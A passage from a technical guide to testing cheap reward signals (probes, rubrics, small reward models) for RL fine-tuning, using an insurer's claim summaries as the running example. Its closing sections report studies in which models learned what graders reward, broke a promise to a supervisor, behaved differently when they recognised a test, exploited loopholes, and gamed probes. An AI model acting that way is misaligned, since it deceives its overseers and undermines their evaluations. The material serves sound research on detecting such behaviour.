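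They also found that the policy exploited a fixed probe by writing more and more problems on a single topic. To counter this, they trained several probes and used the lowest score as the reward. If three probes score a problem 2.1, 1.8 and −0.5, the reward is −0.5, so the policy cannot benefit from a quirk that only one probe has. This reduced the collapse onto a single topic, and the policy still produced 86% more useful problems than the untrained model.

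Other experiments show that an internal signal can become unreliable once training optimises it. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles for a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. A linear probe on the model's hidden states identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but adding the probe to the reward made performance collapse. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a similar failure in robotics. Choosing a robot's actions by internal features that had seemed related to success greatly raised the internal reward, but the robot did not succeed more often.

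A forum post, *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, reports a better result from combining internal features with a right-or-wrong reward. When twenty features were used to reward each token separately, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights improved from 64% to 83% on GSM8K. The model reached 76% when the same features were used to score whole answers. But 64% is a low starting score for this test, so some of the gain may have come from formatting.

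A more cautious approach is to use the probe as a filter and have a separate checker supply the reward. *Drop the Act* (2026) does this to discourage reasoning that a model writes only for show. If the probe's average score for a rollout reaches a set threshold, the rollout's reward and advantage are both set to zero. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct and the probe flags one of them. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73 for the accepted correct rollout, 0 for the flagged one and −0.58 for each wrong one. The policy can still learn to stay below the threshold. But a low probe score doesn't increase the reward for a wrong answer, and once a correct answer is below the threshold, lowering its score further doesn't increase its reward.

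## Testing a cheap reward with few labels

A probe, a rubric or a small reward model may cost almost nothing to run, but a team still needs trustworthy labels to check whether the scores track real quality. Teams that choose a cheap reward usually have few such labels, so they need to know how much they can learn from a small test.

### What 200 labels can measure

Suppose the insurer's experts compare 200 pairs of summaries, and a reward model picks the same summary as the expert in 160 of them, or 80%. A different 200 pairs would have given a slightly different result. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

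margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured agreement and n is the number of pairs. With 200 pairs the margin is about 5.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. With 50 pairs it is about 11 points, and with 1,000 it is 2.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

The formula assumes the pairs are independent. If the insurer takes five pairs from each of 40 claims, the scorer may tend to get all five pairs from a claim right or all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same claim, the 200 pairs give only as much information as about 91 independent ones, and the margin grows to 8.2 points. Taking one pair from each of 200 claims avoids this, but the experts then have more files to read.

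Two hundred labelled pairs may be too few to show which of two scorers is better. Suppose scorer A agrees with the experts on 80% of the pairs and scorer B on 85%. If only B is right on 20 pairs and only A is right on 10, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.3 points, so B's lead could be due to chance. Pairs on which the scorers agree don't help show which is better, so the insurer can run both on a large pool of unlabelled pairs and ask the experts to label only the disagreements. If the scorers disagree on 15% of pairs, 100 such labels are about as informative for this comparison as 670 random ones.

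Experts also make mistakes, which limits how often a scorer can agree with them. If each expert label is right 84% of the time, as the 73% agreement among OpenAI's labellers would imply, even a perfect scorer would match only 84% of the labels. A scorer with 80% measured agreement would then be right about 94% of the time ((0.80 − 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.16)), provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the experts' mistakes. Having a second expert label 50 of the pairs gives a rough estimate of this effect.

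### Labels to keep out of training

A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has so many weights that it can almost always separate 400 training examples perfectly, even with random labels. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on new examples. The test labels have to come from other answers, and preferably from other claims, because the test score might otherwise depend on the probe having been trained on the same claims.

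Choosing between scorers also uses up test labels. If the insurer tries ten scorers that are all truly 80% accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated, the best of them will score about 84% on 200 pairs by luck. The effect is smaller if the scorers tend to make the same mistakes, but the insurer still needs one set of labels to choose a scorer and another to measure its accuracy.

Cross-validation wastes fewer labels. With 500 labels, the insurer could set aside 100 and divide the other 400 into five parts by claim. It would then train the scorer five times, each time on four parts, and test it on the remaining part. This tests the scorer on all 400 labels, but never on examples it was trained on, and the final version can still train on all 400. Retraining a probe five times takes little time. The 100 labels set aside then give a final measurement with a margin of about 8 points.

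Labels collected before training can't cover the answers the model will write halfway through it, so the insurer should hold back some of its experts' time as well as some of its existing labels.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

The same percentage can result from very different kinds of error. In this invented example, a scorer estimates the probability that each of six summaries is good.

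| Expert's verdict | Scores |
|---|---|
| Good | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 |
| Bad | 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 |

Accuracy is the share of cases the scorer gets right. For single answers, it depends on the cut-off for calling an answer good. At a cut-off of 0.5, the scorer calls all six summaries good and is 50% accurate, but at 0.65 it is 83% accurate.

Ranking quality is usually measured as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here, the good summary scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUC is 0.89.

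A scorer is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The six scores average 0.75, but only half the summaries are good, so this scorer is overconfident.

Best-of-N depends only on how the scorer ranks answers to the same prompt, so subtracting 0.25 from every score would improve the calibration without changing which answer wins. A scorer that only separates easy claims from hard ones may have a high AUC over the whole dataset and still be useless for choosing between two summaries of one claim. Accuracy on preference pairs avoids this problem because both answers in a pair have the same prompt.

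Policy training depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their ranking. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group with scores of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 gets the same advantages as one with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, even if the differences in the first group are only noise. Without the division, the first group's advantages are 20 times smaller than the second's, which is appropriate only if the first group's answers are almost equally good. Calibration matters even more when a reward adds up several probes' estimates or uses a cut-off to decide which claims to flag.

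Measuring calibration takes many labels. If the insurer sorts 200 answers into ten bands by score, each band has 20 answers and a margin of error of up to about 22 percentage points. Two or three wider bands are more realistic.

### What benchmark scores predict

Downloading the reward model with the best public test score would be much cheaper, but that score may not predict how well the model does on other tests. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, results on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. The last column below averages scores on the six other benchmarks in their main comparison.

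| Scorer | RewardBench | Average of six others |
|---|---|---|
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2, 27 billion weights | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion weights | 85.2 | 68.6 |

These are some of the clearest reversals, and the last scorer is Skywork's own. Another model, with 70 billion weights, did well on both measures, scoring 95.1 and 70.2. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the top of the ranking provides less independent evidence than it seems to.

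The newer tests still evaluate only the scorer, but a team wants to know whether a policy improves when it trains against that scorer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Across 17 reward models that its developers trained and used for reinforcement learning, its scores correlated at 0.97 with the original RewardBench and at 0.89 to 0.96 with three other tests. A group of models that ranges from weak to strong is easier to rank than a group of leaders with similar scores, which may explain why these results seem inconsistent with those from Liu and colleagues. Strong agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that any of them predicts the results of training.

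A benchmark can be useful when it resembles the task. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models that scored higher on its test produced larger best-of-N gains in code and maths for one 13-billion-parameter model. No public benchmark contains the insurer's claims, so the insurer can use public scores to shortlist reward models but not to make the final choice.

A small best-of-N trial is a better test. The starting model writes 16 summaries for each of 50 claims, the scorer picks one, and an expert compares it with a summary picked at random, without being told which is which. If the expert prefers the scorer's choice for 33 of the 50 claims, a rate of 66% with a margin of error of 13 points, the scorer very probably helps. Fifty labels are enough because the trial directly measures the effect of selecting by the score. Repeating it with 64 summaries per claim would give an early warning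 if stronger selection made the results worse.

### Grading fresh rollouts

Good results before training don't last, because the policy moves towards answers that the scorer overrates. The insurer's 300-step run could stop every 50 steps for an expert to compare 30 new summaries with the starting model's summaries of the same claims. Six checks need 180 labels, which cost $900 at $5 each. An invented run might look like this:

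| Step | Average reward | Expert prefers the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | – |
| 100 | 0.74 | 19 of 30 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 20 of 30 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 17 of 30 |

The reward keeps rising while the expert's preference stalls, which is the main sign of overoptimisation. But the fall from 20 to 17 is only three summaries, well within the margin of error. If the insurer has saved the policies from steps 200 and 300, it can compare them directly on 60 further claims. If the expert prefers the earlier policy on 38 of the 60, or 63%, the margin of error is 12 points, so the result is just enough to justify going back to that policy.

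Random samples are good for estimating average quality but often miss rare failures. If none of 30 sampled summaries contains an invented fact, the true share of summaries that do could still be nearly 10%. This is another reason for the expert to also read the highest-scoring summaries. A program can track average length, the share of scores near the maximum and the share of tied groups at every step, because these need no labels. A sudden change in any of them is a good reason to do the next check early.

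### Using several reward models

If different scorers make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with an artificial labeller, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting points and a different order of examples, and combined their scores in three ways:

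mean = average of the five scores

worst case = lowest of the five scores

uncertainty-weighted = average − λ × variance of the five scores

Suppose four models score an answer 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2, and the fifth overrates it at 4.8. The mean is 2.6, so this answer ranks above one that all five score at 2.3. The worst case is 1.9, and the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is about 2.0, so the second answer ranks higher under either of these rules.

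To imitate human disagreement, Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean still overoptimised when the labels were noisy. For reward models with 44 million weights, the final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

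Overoptimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced final performance.

These were small models from the Pythia family, trained on up to 46,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues still used the worst-case rule for their probes in 2026. But no way of combining scores can correct a mistake that all the scorers share. Coste and colleagues found that giving each model less data made it worse, so a team with few labels should probably train every probe on all the labels and vary the language model or layer that each probe reads.

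### Sending uncertain cases to a better grader

Disagreement between scorers also shows where a more expensive grader would be most useful. Liu and colleagues used a reward model's confidence similarly to clean their data, and the insurer could use disagreement this way during training. At the prices used earlier, having Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge all 9,600 groups of eight summaries in the insurer's run would cost about $1,040, while judging only the 10% of groups on which the cheap scorers disagree most would cost about $104. The insurer should send Sonnet whole groups, because GRPO compares the summaries within a group and two graders may use the scale differently.

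This fails when the cheap scorer is confident and wrong, since those cases never reach the better grader. Also sending the better grader a random 1% of the other groups would add only about $10 and show how often this happens. The better grader has its own biases, so a human expert should check some of its verdicts.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

All these checks compare the reward with the policy's answers. In 2026, researchers began to measure whether a model gives good answers because users want them or because it expects a grader to reward them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. This is harder to detect because the two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

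To separate them, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their graders:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, about an imaginary world. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. In another set, the preferences are reversed.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the tested model on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the users prefer, never how AI models respond, so the copies can't simply imitate an example.
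3. Both copies do the same coding tasks. The difference in how often they use the style is the measure:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the users prefer it

The grader and the users need to have opposite preferences, because a model that learned only that graders like a certain style might adopt it assuming users like it too.

The team applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The average gap in favour of the grader across 14 coding tests grew during the run, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

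In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint looked either very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

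The measure also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. On one coding style, the average gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 33 to 86 points after another team trained it to cheat on tests. The measure was less reliable for a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

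The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after its training with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it limits how far the o3 result extends but does not contradict it.

### What this means for narrow, short runs

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at first.

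If a run spreads 1,000 updates over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps on only one kind is reinforced about 10 times, while a strategy that helps on all of them can be reinforced 1,000 times. If all 1,000 updates are on claims summaries, a habit that helps only with those can be reinforced as often as the general strategy.

This suggests that the insurer's 300-step run is less likely to create a general reward-seeker than a large run on a million varied tasks. But the insurer's starting model has already had reinforcement learning from its developer, and gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 33 points before anyone trained it to cheat. A narrow run can also teach a model to exploit a specific loophole. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit those loopholes without being told to.

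Reward-seeking would also weaken the insurer's checks, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The expert should therefore grade summaries from ordinary use, with nothing in the prompt about grading. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of cases but acted to satisfy them in 39–42%. The insurer also can't rely on describing an imaginary grader in the prompt, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised this as a test and chose the answer they predicted the testers wanted.

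None of these studies measured reward-seeking before and after training a model for a few hundred steps on a single business task against a score from a probe, a rubric or a small reward model. Such training could strengthen, weaken or leave unchanged any reward-seeking already present in the starting model. A small team could run this experiment, because the open-model version used LoRA and about 20 million tokens of synthetic documents for each copy.
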